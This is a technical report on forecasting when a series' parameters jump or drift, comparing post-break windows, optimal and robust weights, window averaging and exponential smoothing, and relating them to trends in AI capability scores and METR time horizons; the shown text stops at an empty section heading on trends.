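# Forecasting under structural breaks: adaptive weighting, break detection and the trends in AI capability and compute

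## What a change in the process does to a forecast

A statistical forecast of a time series, such as a country's monthly inflation rate or the score of the best AI model on the market, is based on the series' past values. The forecaster assumes that some process generated the data, estimates its constants from those values and projects the process forward. This works as long as the constants do not change. Econometricians call a change in them a structural break and have long studied how to forecast when one occurs. Analysts of AI now face the same problem, because they extrapolate trends in capability and computing power from short records in which the pace may have changed.

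After a process changes, new data are few and old data may describe a process that no longer exists. In February 2022, when the latest figure for British inflation was 5.4%, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 7.1% that spring and fall to 5.5% by the first quarter of 2023. Inflation in that quarter was 10.2%. Pesaran and Smith (2024) point out in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* that the Bank had estimated its models on the previous 30 years, when inflation was low, and so gave little weight to the 1970s and 1980s. The reason, according to the Bank's chief economist, was that monetary policy had worked differently in those decades. Other central banks missed by similar amounts, and a large enough shock can produce such a miss without any lasting change in the process. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that old data are useless.

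### Kinds of change

A parameter is a number in the assumed process that stays fixed while the observations vary. A natural description of the series 10, 11, 9, 10, 9, 11 is a mean of 10 plus noise, where the mean and the variance of the noise are both parameters. A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in a parameter. In the series 10, 11, 9, 15, 14, 16, the mean moves from 10 to 15 after the third observation and stays there. The series 10, 11, 25, 9, 10 has no break, because only one value is unusual and the next ones are close to 10 again. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) also counts a change in the variance of the noise alone as a break.

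Drift is continuous change in a parameter through many small steps, which may all go in one direction or may wander. In a growing series, a level shift is a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old rate, and a slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. The table leaves out noise to make the patterns visible.

| Change | Series | Step between neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
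| None | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 2 throughout |
| Level shift | 2, 4, 6, 8, 15, 17, 19 | 2, apart from a single step of 7 |
| Slope change | 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 17 | 2, then 3 |
| Drift of the slope | 2, 4, 6.2, 8.6, 11.2, 14, 17 | 2, then 0.2 more each time |

The slope change and the drifting slope both start at 2 and end at 17, and the two series are never more than 0.6 apart, so a little noise would hide the difference. Ten periods later, however, a series that keeps rising by 3 per period reaches 47, while one whose increases keep growing by 0.2 each period reaches 58.

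Pesaran and Smith call frequent, small changes in the parameters "continuous" breaks and rare, large ones "discrete" breaks. This report calls the first kind drift. In the phrase "random walk with drift", however, "drift" means the average step of the series, which may never change.

### Where forecast error comes from

Forecasters usually score a method by its mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over many forecasts. Errors of 1, −2 and 3 give an MSFE of (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. Squaring makes a large error count for much more than a small one.

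The MSFE is the variance of the noise plus the average squared error in the forecaster's estimate of the mean. An outcome is the current mean of the process plus new noise, and a forecast is an estimate of that mean, so the forecast error is the difference between the noise and the estimation error. Squaring this difference gives the square of each plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the new noise is unrelated to anything the forecaster knows. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves this in general form, on the condition that no information from the future leaks into the forecast. If it does, the cross term can be positive or negative, and the MSFE can fall below the variance of the noise.

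The forecast's own error has two parts. Suppose one could rerun history many times with new noise. The average error over all the reruns is the bias; the scatter of the estimates around their own average is the estimation variance. Hence

$$\text{MSFE} = \text{noise variance} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{estimation variance}.$$

The noise variance is the same for every method, so a forecaster can influence only the sum of the other two terms, the excess MSFE. This excess comes from the bias that outdated data create and the variance that results from having too little data.

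An example with 100 observations illustrates the trade-off between them. It uses the location model, the simplest test case in this field, in which observations scatter around a mean that may change. The noise has variance 1, and the mean is 0 for the first 80 observations and 1 for the last 20. The task is to forecast observation 101, assuming no further break occurs.

The average of all 100 observations has an expected value of 0.2. The true mean is now 1, so the bias is −0.8 and its square is 0.64. Adding the estimation variance of 1/100 gives an excess MSFE of 0.65. Someone who knows the date of the break can average only the last 20 observations, which gives no bias and an estimation variance of 1/20, so the excess is 0.05. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives total MSFEs of 1.65 and 1.05.

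Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive the formula for a window of any length. Write *n* for the number of recent observations in the window, *v* for the number that have arrived since the break, and *λ* for the size of the jump in standard deviations of the noise. For windows that reach back to the break or beyond it,

$$\text{excess MSFE} = \lambda^2\left(\frac{n-v}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n}.$$

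For shorter windows the first term is zero. In the example this gives:

| Observations in the window | Squared bias | Estimation variance | Excess MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 40 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.010 | 0.650 |

Changing the window to reduce bias increases variance, and vice versa. Here the jump is large and 20 observations are a fair number, so bias is the greater danger. If the jump is only 0.2, the full-sample mean does better, with an excess of about 0.036 compared with 0.05 for the post-break mean. The two methods tie at a jump of exactly 0.25. Below that size, a forecaster does better by averaging all the data than by discarding the pre-break data, even if they know for certain that a break happened and when. Pesaran and Timmermann established the general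 point for regression models and noted that most earlier work had overlooked it.

More data reduces a forecast's variance but not its bias from outdated observations. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) considers a series of 500 observations whose mean shifts exactly halfway through. The average of all 500 is midway between the old and new means, so its squared bias is a quarter of the squared shift. The squared bias would be the same with 5,000 observations if half of them were outdated.

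Under drift, every past observation is a little out of date, and older ones are generally more so. Choosing how much past data to use still involves the same trade-off. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared windows of different lengths on monthly US inflation between 1948 and 2017, and windows of 120 to 240 months seemed a good choice. Shorter windows suffered from estimation error and longer ones from gradual change.

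In the example, a well-informed forecaster scores 1.05, of which 1.00 is the noise floor. A single forecast, or a handful, is therefore weak evidence of which method is better, even when the methods differ as much as these two do.

### Growth trends and logarithms

Many series of interest grow by multiplication. A quantity that doubles every period runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and no straight line fits it. Its logarithms to base 2 run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. In general, if a quantity starts at $y_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months

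$$\log_2 y_t = \log_2 y_0 + \frac{t}{d},$$

which is a straight line with a slope of $1/d$ doublings per month. A constant doubling time is thus a constant slope, and a change in the doubling time is a slope change. The series 1, 2, 4, 16, 64 becomes 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, where the doubling time has halved after the third value.

Logarithms also keep the largest values from dominating the fit. A 10% error is 6 seconds on a quantity of one minute and an hour on a quantity of ten hours, but both errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale. In the original units, the last few points would almost entirely determine the curve that minimises squared errors.

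The example of the 100 observations carries over to growth. Pesaran and Pick treat the observations as the successive steps of a series that moves each period by an average amount plus noise. The mean of the steps is then the growth rate, and a jump in that mean is a slope change in the series itself. Errors in a growth rate accumulate. A forecaster who uses all 100 steps expects growth 0.8 too low per period, and after ten periods the forecast is on average 8 too low. The excess MSFE grows with the square of the horizon, from 0.65 to 65, while the noise merely adds up from 1 to 10. The total ten periods ahead comes to 75, against 15 for the forecaster who uses the last 20 steps. An overlooked slope change is for this reason a far more serious matter in a long-range forecast than in a forecast of the next observation. (The exact figures hold for series in which the noise accumulates too.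 Where it scatters around a fixed line, the variances follow a different formula.)

### Two measures of AI capability

Most of the AI evidence comes from two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale so that old and new models can be compared even if they never took the same test. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and more on an easier one. The unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, sets no maximum, and treats only differences between scores as meaningful. In Epoch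 AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. These scores are estimates, and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. At a 50% success rate, a two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The human times are partly estimates, and errors in them carry over into the horizon.

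Analysts fit straight lines to the logarithm of the time horizon and to the untransformed ECI. These practices are roughly consistent because, according to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points matched about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The ECI scale is meant to be linear, so that 10 points represent the same improvement anywhere on it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any measure of AI capability has units of equal size in this sense. If he is right, a gentle upward curve in a score may reflect the scale as much as the models, since another scale could straighten it. A sharp kink depends less on the scale, because it remains a kink under any smooth rescaling. A forecast of the score itself can still be right or wrong, even if equal gains in points don't represent equal improvements.

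### Two ways to treat old data

Some forecasting methods discount old data continuously. Exponential smoothing, for example, gives each observation a constant fraction of the weight of the next newer one. Other methods look for the date of a sudden change and re-estimate the parameters from the data after it. Each approach suits a different kind of change. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the weights that minimise the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). These are largely the weights of exponential smoothing when the parameters drift, but they are different when the parameters change suddenly.

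A forecaster rarely knows which process is at work. Pesaran and Pick observe that the size of a break is hard to estimate soon after it happens, when the estimate would help most, because few observations have followed it. Once many have, the estimate is good but makes little difference. It therefore remains unclear which family of methods forecasts better and under what conditions, whether forecasters can distinguish a jump from drift in a record of realistic length, and what the AI series show when analysts apply these methods to them.

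## The best forecast after one sudden jump

The problem is easiest to solve when the forecaster knows that the mean jumped once, when it jumped and by how much. Nobody has this knowledge in practice, but the solution shows the most that old data can improve the forecast, and it is the benchmark for methods that require less information.

Take the location model with $T_1$ observations before the jump and $T_2$ after it. The noise has variance 1 throughout, and the jump is $\lambda$ standard deviations of the noise. The forecast is a weighted average of all the observations, with weights that sum to one. Let $a$ be the total weight on the old observations, which leaves $1-a$ for the new ones. Every old observation is out of date by the same amount, so the bias is $a\lambda$ however the forecaster divides $a$ among them. Equal weights within each group then give the smallest variance, because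 the observations in a group differ only in their noise. Each old observation gets $a/T_1$, each new one gets $(1-a)/T_2$, and

$$\text{excess MSFE} = a^2\lambda^2 + \frac{a^2}{T_1} + \frac{(1-a)^2}{T_2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the optimal weight on old data:

$$a = \frac{1/T_2}{\lambda^2 + 1/T_1 + 1/T_2}.$$

At this value, the excess MSFE equals the weight of a single new observation, $(1-a)/T_2$. Pesaran and colleagues derive the same solution in different notation.

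The optimal $a$ gets smaller as the jump gets larger, but it never reaches zero. Suppose a forecaster uses only new data and then moves 1% of the weight to the old data. With 80 old observations, 20 new ones and a jump of 1, the squared bias rises from zero to 0.0001, while the variance falls by about 0.001. The squared bias grows with the square of the weight on old data, whereas the fall in variance is roughly proportional to that weight when it is small. Giving the old data a small enough weight therefore always lowers the expected squared error, although the best weight may be tiny.

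In this example, the optimal total weight on the 80 old observations is 0.047. This gives an excess MSFE of 0.048, compared with 0.050 for the average of the 20 new observations. The noise adds 1 to both figures, so the improvement is about 0.2% of the total MSFE. If the jump is only 0.2, the optimal weight on the old observations is 0.49, and the excess MSFE is 0.026, compared with 0.036 for the full-sample average and 0.050 for the average of the new observations.

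One can also treat the two averages as two measurements of today's mean. The new average has an expected squared error of $1/T_2$. The old average has one of $\lambda^2 + 1/T_1$, because it is both noisy and out of date. The optimal weights are inversely proportional to these errors, which means that the old data together are worth

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2 + 1/T_1}$$

new observations. At a jump of 1, the 80 old observations are worth slightly less than one new observation. At a jump of 0.2 they are worth 19. Even an unlimited supply of old data is never worth more than $1/\lambda^2$ new observations, which is 25 at a jump of 0.2 and a quarter of one observation at a jump of 2.

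### When discarding old data beats keeping all of it

Many forecasters choose between two simpler options, the average of everything and the average of the data since the break. By the window formula given earlier, the post-break average has the smaller excess MSFE only if

$$\lambda^2 > \frac{1}{T_1} + \frac{1}{T_2}.$$

With 80 old and 20 new observations, the right-hand side is 0.0625, which is why the tie mentioned earlier occurs at a jump of 0.25. With only five new observations the jump must exceed 0.46, and with one it must exceed 1.

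The right-hand side is also the variance of the difference between the old and new averages, which is the natural estimate of the jump. Discarding the old data therefore improves the forecast on average only if the true jump is larger than one standard error of its estimate. A jump of that size is hard to detect, because the usual 5% test requires an estimate of about two standard errors, even when the date of the jump is known in advance.

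Exactly at the threshold, keeping the old data and discarding it both give an excess of 0.050 in the example. The optimal weights put a total of 0.4 on the old data and reduce the excess to 0.030.

Optimal weights can also improve the forecast more when the post-break record is short. With 95 observations before the break, five after it and a jump of 0.5, Pesaran and colleagues report that the post-break average has a total MSFE equal to 97% of the full-sample average's. Optimal weights lower this to 90%. With a jump of 2, both figures are about 26%, so the simple post-break window is good enough.

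### Choosing a window instead of weights

Pesaran and Timmermann, whose work on estimation windows appeared in its journal version in 2007, consider a forecaster who gives every observation either full weight or none. The window may reach back beyond the break. In the location model, the window length that minimises the MSFE is

$$n = \frac{T_2}{1 - \dfrac{1}{2\lambda^2 T_2}},$$

provided that $\lambda^2$ is at least half of $1/T_1 + 1/T_2$. For smaller jumps the best window is the whole sample. The formula always gives a window longer than the post-break window, although rounding to whole observations can remove the difference.

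At a jump of 1 in the example, the best window has 21 observations and is barely better than using only the 20 after the jump. At a jump of 0.2, the best window has 53 observations. Its excess is 0.034, which is closer to that of the full-sample average than to that of the optimal weights. This window gives 33 old observations the same weight as new ones and leaves out the other 47, although all 80 are equally out of date. The optimal weights include all 80, each with a bit less than a quarter of the weight of a new observation.

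The best window, like the optimal weights, depends on the date and size of the break. For forecasters who know neither, Pesaran and Timmermann suggest averaging the forecasts from windows of many different lengths. Newer observations appear in more of the windows, so averaging gradually discounts older data. Pesaran and colleagues note that this method works for any model and requires no estimate of the break, but that good information about the break's date and size can still lead to better forecasts.

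### Changes in the noise, regressions and a second jump

A break can also change the variance of the noise. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation of the noise doubles, each old observation should get four times the weight of a new one. The old data are then the better data. If both the mean and the noise change, each new observation gets

$$q^2 + T_1\lambda^2$$

times the weight of an old one, where $q$ is the old standard deviation divided by the new one and $\lambda$ is the jump in units of the new noise. Unless the jump is very small or the old sample very short, the second term dominates, and the change in the noise makes little difference.

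Pesaran and colleagues extend the analysis to regressions, where the forecast depends on other variables. For example, GDP growth might be forecast from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. With a single explanatory variable and a reasonably long sample from before the break, the weights are again constant on each side of the break. The only change to the formula is that $\lambda^2$, now the squared jump in the coefficient, is multiplied by the average square of the variable.

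With several variables, the exact weights differ between observations even within a regime (a stretch between breaks) and must be computed numerically. When the old sample is very long and the post-break sample stays short, the weights become constant within each regime again, and their size depends on the values of the variables in the period to be forecast. Suppose the effect of the interest-rate gap on growth has changed but the constant in the equation has not. If the gap will be zero next period, the break does not affect the forecast, and old and new observations deserve equal weight as long as the noise is unchanged. If the gap will be large, old data should get much less weight. These derivations exclude models that use past values of the series itself, which are studied through simulations instead.

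After two jumps, the newest regime may not get the largest weights. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations. Expressed in the location model, the mean is 0.5 below today's level for the first 30 observations, 1.5 above it for the next 30, and at today's level for the last 40. The optimal weights on each observation are 0.0136 in the first regime, 0.0046 in the second and 0.0113 in the third. The oldest data are too low and the middle data too high, so giving the oldest a large weight and the middle a small one makes their biases nearly cancel. The excess MSFE is 0.011, against 0.025 for the average of the last 40 observations. Such precise cancellation requires accurate knowledge of both jumps, so the example is hard to apply in practice.

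### When the date and size are unknown

Plugging estimates of the break's date and size into the formula for the weights loses much of the gain that the true values would give. In simulations by Pesaran and colleagues with 95 observations before the jump and five after it, and a jump of 1, weights based on the true date and size reduced the MSFE by 40% compared with the full-sample average. Weights based on estimates reduced it by only 17%. At a jump of 0.5, the true values reduced the MSFE by 11%, while the estimates increased it by about 2%.

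Noise contributes to the problem by inflating the estimated size of the jump. With 80 old and 20 new observations, a known date and a true jump of 0.2, the square of the estimated jump averages 0.10, while the true square is 0.04. Putting that average into the formula gives old data a weight of 0.30 instead of the optimal 0.49.

Errors in the date of a jump usually do more harm than errors in its size. If the jump is 1 but the forecaster believes it was 2, the weight on old data falls from 0.047 to 0.012, and the excess MSFE rises by only 0.001. If the forecaster dates the break ten observations too early and averages the last 30, the excess is 0.144, compared with 0.050 for the correct date. Dating it ten observations too late gives 0.100. Pesaran and colleagues find similarly that in long samples, uncertainty about the size of a jump affects the weights by an amount of order $1/T^2$, where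 $T$ is the total number of observations, while the effect of uncertainty about the date is of order $1/T$.

If the date is reasonably clear and only the size is in doubt, a forecaster can mix the two simple averages. The optimal weights in the location model are equivalent to a share $s$ on the full-sample average and $1-s$ on the post-break average, with

$$s = \frac{1/T_1 + 1/T_2}{\lambda^2 + 1/T_1 + 1/T_2}.$$

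This share is one half at the threshold for discarding old data and falls towards zero as the jump grows. The econometrician Shahnaz Parsaeian and her co-authors have proposed a combined estimator of this kind for regressions. The full-sample estimate has less variance but more bias than the post-break estimate, and its weight falls as the measured gap between the two widens. A forecaster can therefore reduce the influence of old data gradually instead of deciding whether a break is large enough to discard them. The forecaster still needs a break date to compute the post-break estimate.

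Pesaran and colleagues also derive weights that need neither date nor size, which they call robust optimal weights. In a long sample, the optimal weights after a jump of any given size are close to zero for each old observation and close to $1/T_2$ for each new one. If the forecaster considers every date equally likely, the natural step is to average these weights over all possible dates. The most recent observations come after nearly every possible break and so get a large weight. The earliest ones come after very few. The average works out as

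$$w_t = -\frac{\ln(1 - t/T)}{T-1} \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T-1, \qquad w_T = \frac{\ln T}{T-1},$$

where $t = 1$ is the oldest observation. Because the formula is an approximation, one then divides all the weights by their sum to make them add up to one. With 100 observations, the newest gets a weight of 0.045, the 90th gets 0.023, the 50th 0.007 and the oldest 0.0001.

These weights decline smoothly with age even though they assume a single sudden jump. Gradual discounting is therefore a sensible response to a sudden change at an unknown date, even for a forecaster who doesn't believe in drift. Pesaran and colleagues compare the weights' shape to those of window averaging and exponential smoothing. The match with exponential smoothing is imperfect because the robust weights decline more slowly with age when the record is longer, so no single discount factor fits every sample. When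 Pesaran and colleagues fitted exponential weights to the optimal weights averaged over unknown dates, the best discount factor ranged from 0.944 to 0.994, and exponential smoothing generally gave too little weight to the newest observations.

The next table applies these methods to the example with 80 old and 20 new observations. The figures come from the formulas and assume that any information the forecaster has about the break is correct.

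| Method | What the forecaster knows | Excess MSFE, jump of 0.2 | Excess MSFE, jump of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sample average | Nothing | 0.036 | 0.650 |
| Post-break average | Date | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Best single window | Date and size | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| Optimal weights | Date and size | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| Robust weights, all dates | Nothing | 0.029 | 0.249 |
| Robust weights, last quarter | Date within the last quarter | 0.067 | 0.067 |
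| Exponential smoothing, discount factor 0.95 | Nothing | 0.031 | 0.152 |

At the small jump, the robust weights are close to optimal without using any information about the break, and they do much better than the post-break average. They remain better up to a jump of about 0.36. At a jump of 1, they are five times as bad as the post-break average because almost half of their weight is still on outdated data.

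A rough idea of the date removes most of that loss. The "last quarter" row is for a forecaster who is sure that the break fell within the last 25 observations but not in the last two, and who therefore ignores the first 75 observations and averages over the remaining dates. The excess is then almost the same at both jumps. This is a great improvement at the large jump, but ignoring the first 75 observations is a mistake at the small one, where they would have been useful.

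Robust weights also lose some accuracy if no break occurred, because their estimation variance is about $2/T$, twice that of the full-sample average. In a sample of 100, this raises the MSFE from 1.01 to about 1.02, so protecting against an unknown break sacrifices little accuracy.

### Harding's objections

Don Harding, an economist at La Trobe University, discussed a draft of this work at a European Central Bank workshop in May 2012. He thought the results would have a major impact if correct, but doubted that all of them were robust. He objected in *Discussion of Optimal Forecasts* (Harding, 2012) that the derivations treat the variances as known and force the weights to sum to one. He also criticised the use of discount factors between 0.95 and 0.98 without choosing them from the data.

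The first objection still applies to the optimal weights in the 2013 version, because their formula uses the size of the jump relative to the noise, and a forecaster has to estimate both. The objection is weaker against the robust weights, which depend on neither quantity in a long sample. The December 2011 draft already included robust weights, so they are not a response to Harding.

The 2013 version keeps the restriction that the weights sum to one. The weights in Harding's optimum sum to less than one, which pulls the forecast towards zero. This can help even without a break. If the true mean is 1 and the forecaster has 20 observations with noise of variance 1, multiplying their average by 0.95 reduces the excess MSFE from 0.050 to 0.048. However, the best multiplier depends on how far the true mean is from zero, and the true mean is what the forecaster is trying to estimate. It also depends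 on where the scale's zero is, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would produce a forecast of a different temperature. Harding is right that the restricted weights are not the best possible. The restriction is still reasonable for a series with an arbitrary zero, because it ensures that adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the forecast. It is harder to defend for series such as monthly share returns, where a forecaster has good reason to expect a mean close to zero.

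The objection about discount factors does not apply to the simulations in the 2013 version. There Pesaran and colleagues estimate the discount factor from the data or, in regressions, choose the rate of discounting that would have best forecast the last 25 observations. They also weakened a claim in the abstract. In 2011 they wrote that their approach "recovers" the weights of exponential smoothing when the parameters drift, but in the published article they wrote that it "largely recovers" them. They had already given the reason in the 2011 text, where they warned that the match can be poor when the sample is short and the discount factor is close to one.

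## The best forecast when the parameter drifts

When the mean drifts instead of jumping, there is no break date to find. The best forecast gives steadily less weight to older observations, even if the forecaster knows exactly how fast the mean tends to move.

The standard model keeps the location model's noise, with variance 1, and lets the mean follow a random walk:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t.$$

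The steps $\eta_t$ average zero and are independent of each other and of the noise. Their variance is $q$, the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. At $q = 0.01$, a typical step is a tenth of a standard deviation of the noise, which is too small to see in the data. But over 100 periods, the steps typically add up to a movement of 1, the size of the large jump in the earlier example.

The solution uses the same rule as before, that two measurements deserve weights inversely proportional to their error variances. Suppose the forecaster's estimate of the current mean has error variance $V$. The mean then takes another step, which raises the variance of the estimate to $V + q$. The next observation measures the new mean with error variance 1, so its weight should be

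$$K = \frac{V+q}{V+q+1}.$$

The combined estimate has an error variance equal to $K$. After many periods this variance settles at a constant value, so $V = K$. Substituting gives $K^2 + qK - q = 0$, and hence

$$K = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}.$$

Each period the forecaster moves the old estimate towards the new observation by a fraction $K$ of the gap between them. The newest observation therefore has weight $K$ in the estimate, the one before it $K(1-K)$, the next $K(1-K)^2$, and so on. This is exponential smoothing with a discount factor of $1-K$.

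At $q = 0.01$, $K$ is 0.095 and the discount factor is 0.905. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same estimation variance. It equals $(2-K)/K = \sqrt{1+4/q}$, or about 20 here, so quadrupling the drift variance roughly halves it.

| Drift variance $q$ | Weight on newest, $K$ | Discount factor | Effective sample size | Excess MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
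| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 200 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.905 | 20 | 0.105 |
| 0.04 | 0.181 | 0.819 | 10 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 2.2 | 1.618 |

The excess MSFE is $K + q$, where $q$ comes from the change in the mean between the last observation and the forecast period. A longer record does not reduce this excess. With a constant mean, 10,000 observations would make the estimation error negligible, but at $q = 0.01$ nearly all of them would be too old to help.

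The economist Milton Friedman used exponential smoothing in 1956 to describe how consumers forecast their income, but justified it only informally. In 1960, John Muth worked backwards from Friedman's rule to find a process for which it is the best linear forecast. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* repeats his analysis with the updating argument above, known as the Kalman filter, and gets a weight of 0.181 for $q = 0.04$. The same forecast is optimal at every horizon because the future steps average zero, but its error variance grows by $q$ with each additional period ahead.

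The constant $K$ applies only once the record is long. With ten observations and $q = 0.01$, the updating rule gives the newest observation a weight of 0.126. Exponential weights rescaled to sum to one would give it 0.151, which is too much. After 20 observations the correct weight is 0.099, close to its limit, $K$.

A forecaster has to estimate $q$, but moderate errors raise the MSFE only slightly. If the true value is 0.01, using either 0.0025 or 0.04 raises the excess MSFE from 0.105 to 0.130, which increases the total MSFE by about 2%.

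### Rolling windows, averaged windows and kernels

A rolling window of $n$ observations gives each of them a weight of $1/n$ and ignores the rest. When the mean follows a random walk,

$$\text{excess MSFE} = \frac{1}{n} + q\,\frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}.$$

The first term is the estimation variance and the second comes from the movement of the mean. The best length is close to $\sqrt{3/q}$, which is 17 observations when $q = 0.01$. With that window, the excess is 0.121, about 15% more than with exponential smoothing. A single observation is rarely the best window, even under fast drift. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013) show in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change* that the average of the last two observations beats the last one alone unless $q$ is greater than 2.

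Window averaging, described earlier, avoids having to choose a single window length. With 100 observations and a shortest window of 10, the forecaster averages 91 forecasts, one for each window length from 10 to 100. In the averaged forecast, each of the newest ten observations gets a weight of 0.026, and the oldest gets 0.0001.

Pesaran and Pick prove that after a jump this average is less biased than the forecast from the longest window alone. Its variance may be higher, so its MSFE need not be smaller. They also consider several breaks whose dates are spread evenly over the sample and whose sizes do not average out to zero. With the full sample, the expected bias per break is half the average break size. Averaging over windows, the shortest of which is a tenth of the sample, lowers this to slightly more than a quarter. Pesaran and Pick calculate a much larger reduction, of nine tenths,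 because they treat the date of a break as unrelated to whether a given window contains it.

Kernel weights include both rolling windows and exponential smoothing as special cases. A kernel gives an observation's weight as a function of $u$, its age divided by a bandwidth $H$. A flat kernel that drops to zero at age $H$ is a rolling window. The kernel $e^{-u}$ gives exponential smoothing with a discount factor of $e^{-1/H}$, so a factor of 0.905 corresponds to a bandwidth of 10. A triangular kernel, which falls in a straight line to zero, has an excess of 0.108 at $q = 0.01$ with the best bandwidth, hardly worse than the 0.105 of exponential smoothing. The shape of the kernel therefore matters less than the rate of discounting.

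The next table compares the methods on 100 observations in three situations: a constant mean, drift with $q = 0.01$, and a jump of 1 before the last 20 observations. The robust weights are those derived earlier for a jump at an unknown date.

| Method | Excess MSFE, constant mean | Excess MSFE, drift | Excess MSFE, jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sample average | 0.010 | 0.348 | 0.650 |
| Window averaging, shortest window 10 | 0.017 | 0.176 | 0.297 |
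| Robust weights, all dates | 0.020 | 0.156 | 0.249 |
| Rolling window of 17 | 0.059 | 0.121 | 0.059 |
| Exponential smoothing, discount factor 0.905 | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.068 |

The methods that do best when the mean changes do worst when it is constant. Window averaging and the robust weights are compromises that need no estimate of $q$. They halve the error of the full-sample average under drift and add at most 0.01 to it when the mean is constant. The rolling window does well after this jump partly by luck, because its 17 observations all happen to fall among the 20 since the jump.

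### Choosing the discount from past errors

In practice the forecaster knows neither $q$ nor whether the mean follows a random walk. Giraitis and colleagues therefore choose the bandwidth $H$ by comparing how accurately each candidate would have forecast past observations. For each candidate, the forecaster starts at an early date, forecasts the next observation from the data before it, records the squared error, and repeats these steps one period later, through the end of the sample. The forecaster then uses the candidate with the smallest average squared error to forecast the next unknown value.

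They prove that, as the record grows, the MSFE of this forecast approaches that of the best fixed $H$, and that the average of the past squared errors is a consistent estimate of that MSFE. The theorems cover a constant mean, a random walk, smooth trends and a single jump, and allow noise correlated over short intervals. The forecaster does not need to know which case applies.

In theory, how much data the procedure uses depends on how the mean moves. If the mean follows an ordinary random walk, the chosen bandwidth stays bounded however long the record becomes. If the steps shrink as the number of observations $T$ grows, so that the total movement stays bounded, the bandwidth grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ and the excess MSFE falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the mean follows a smooth, bounded curve, the bandwidth grows faster, in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, because neighbouring observations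 are more alike. The rates in the last two cases assume uncorrelated noise.

The chosen bandwidth can be short even when the mean is constant, because recent observations also help to predict noise that carries over from one period to the next. Giraitis and colleagues show that exponential smoothing with a limited bandwidth beats the full-sample average when more than a third of the noise carries over to the next period. This explanation has to be ruled out before the estimated discount factor can be read as a measure of structural change.

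The procedure is slow to respond to a jump. Just before the jump a long window did best, and the errors from that period remain in the average. With rolling windows and uncorrelated noise, the chosen window switches to post-break data only after about

$$\frac{\sqrt{3T}}{\lambda}$$

periods, where $\lambda$ is the size of the jump in standard deviations of the noise. In a record of 100, the wait is about 17 periods for a jump of 1 and 35 for a jump of 0.5. Giraitis and colleagues illustrate this with one simulated series that jumps by 1 at observation 110. The chosen window at first became longer. It began to exclude the old data at around observation 125, close to the 128 that the formula predicts. The guarantee of near-optimal forecasts does not hold during the wait, which is the period when a forecaster would most need it.

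One remedy is to score the candidates only on recent forecasts. Giraitis and colleagues suggest using the data to choose the start of the scoring period jointly with the bandwidth. *Adaptive forecasting*, by Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios, describes a free software package, forecastADAPT, that selects the discount factor by its performance over the last 50 periods unless the user sets another number. A shorter scoring period should reduce the wait, but averaging fewer errors also makes the choice of discount factor noisier.

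After an abrupt change, the errors of the smoothed forecast can all have the same sign for a while, so the package lets the user smooth the errors too and add the result to the forecast. The user can also fit an autoregression, which predicts each value from earlier ones, to any pattern left in the errors. In a simulated example by Dalla and colleagues, the mean moves slowly along a curve, and high noise in one period tends to be followed by low noise in the next. Smoothing alone had an MSFE of 0.39. Adding an autoregression on the errors reduced it to 0.29, compared with a variance of 0.25 for the unpredictable part of the noise. Smoothing the errors did not help, because the mean had no jumps. The package needs at least 21 observations even without the autoregression, which is more than some AI series contain.

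Declining weights are a poor choice for a series that returns to an earlier state, as when a central bank goes back to an old policy. For such cases, Giraitis and colleagues propose first estimating the path of the mean, then computing the weights that would minimise the MSFE if that estimate were correct. An old observation can then get more weight than a newer one if the mean was close to its present level when the old observation was made. Errors in the estimated path lead to errors in the weights.

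### When the series has a trend

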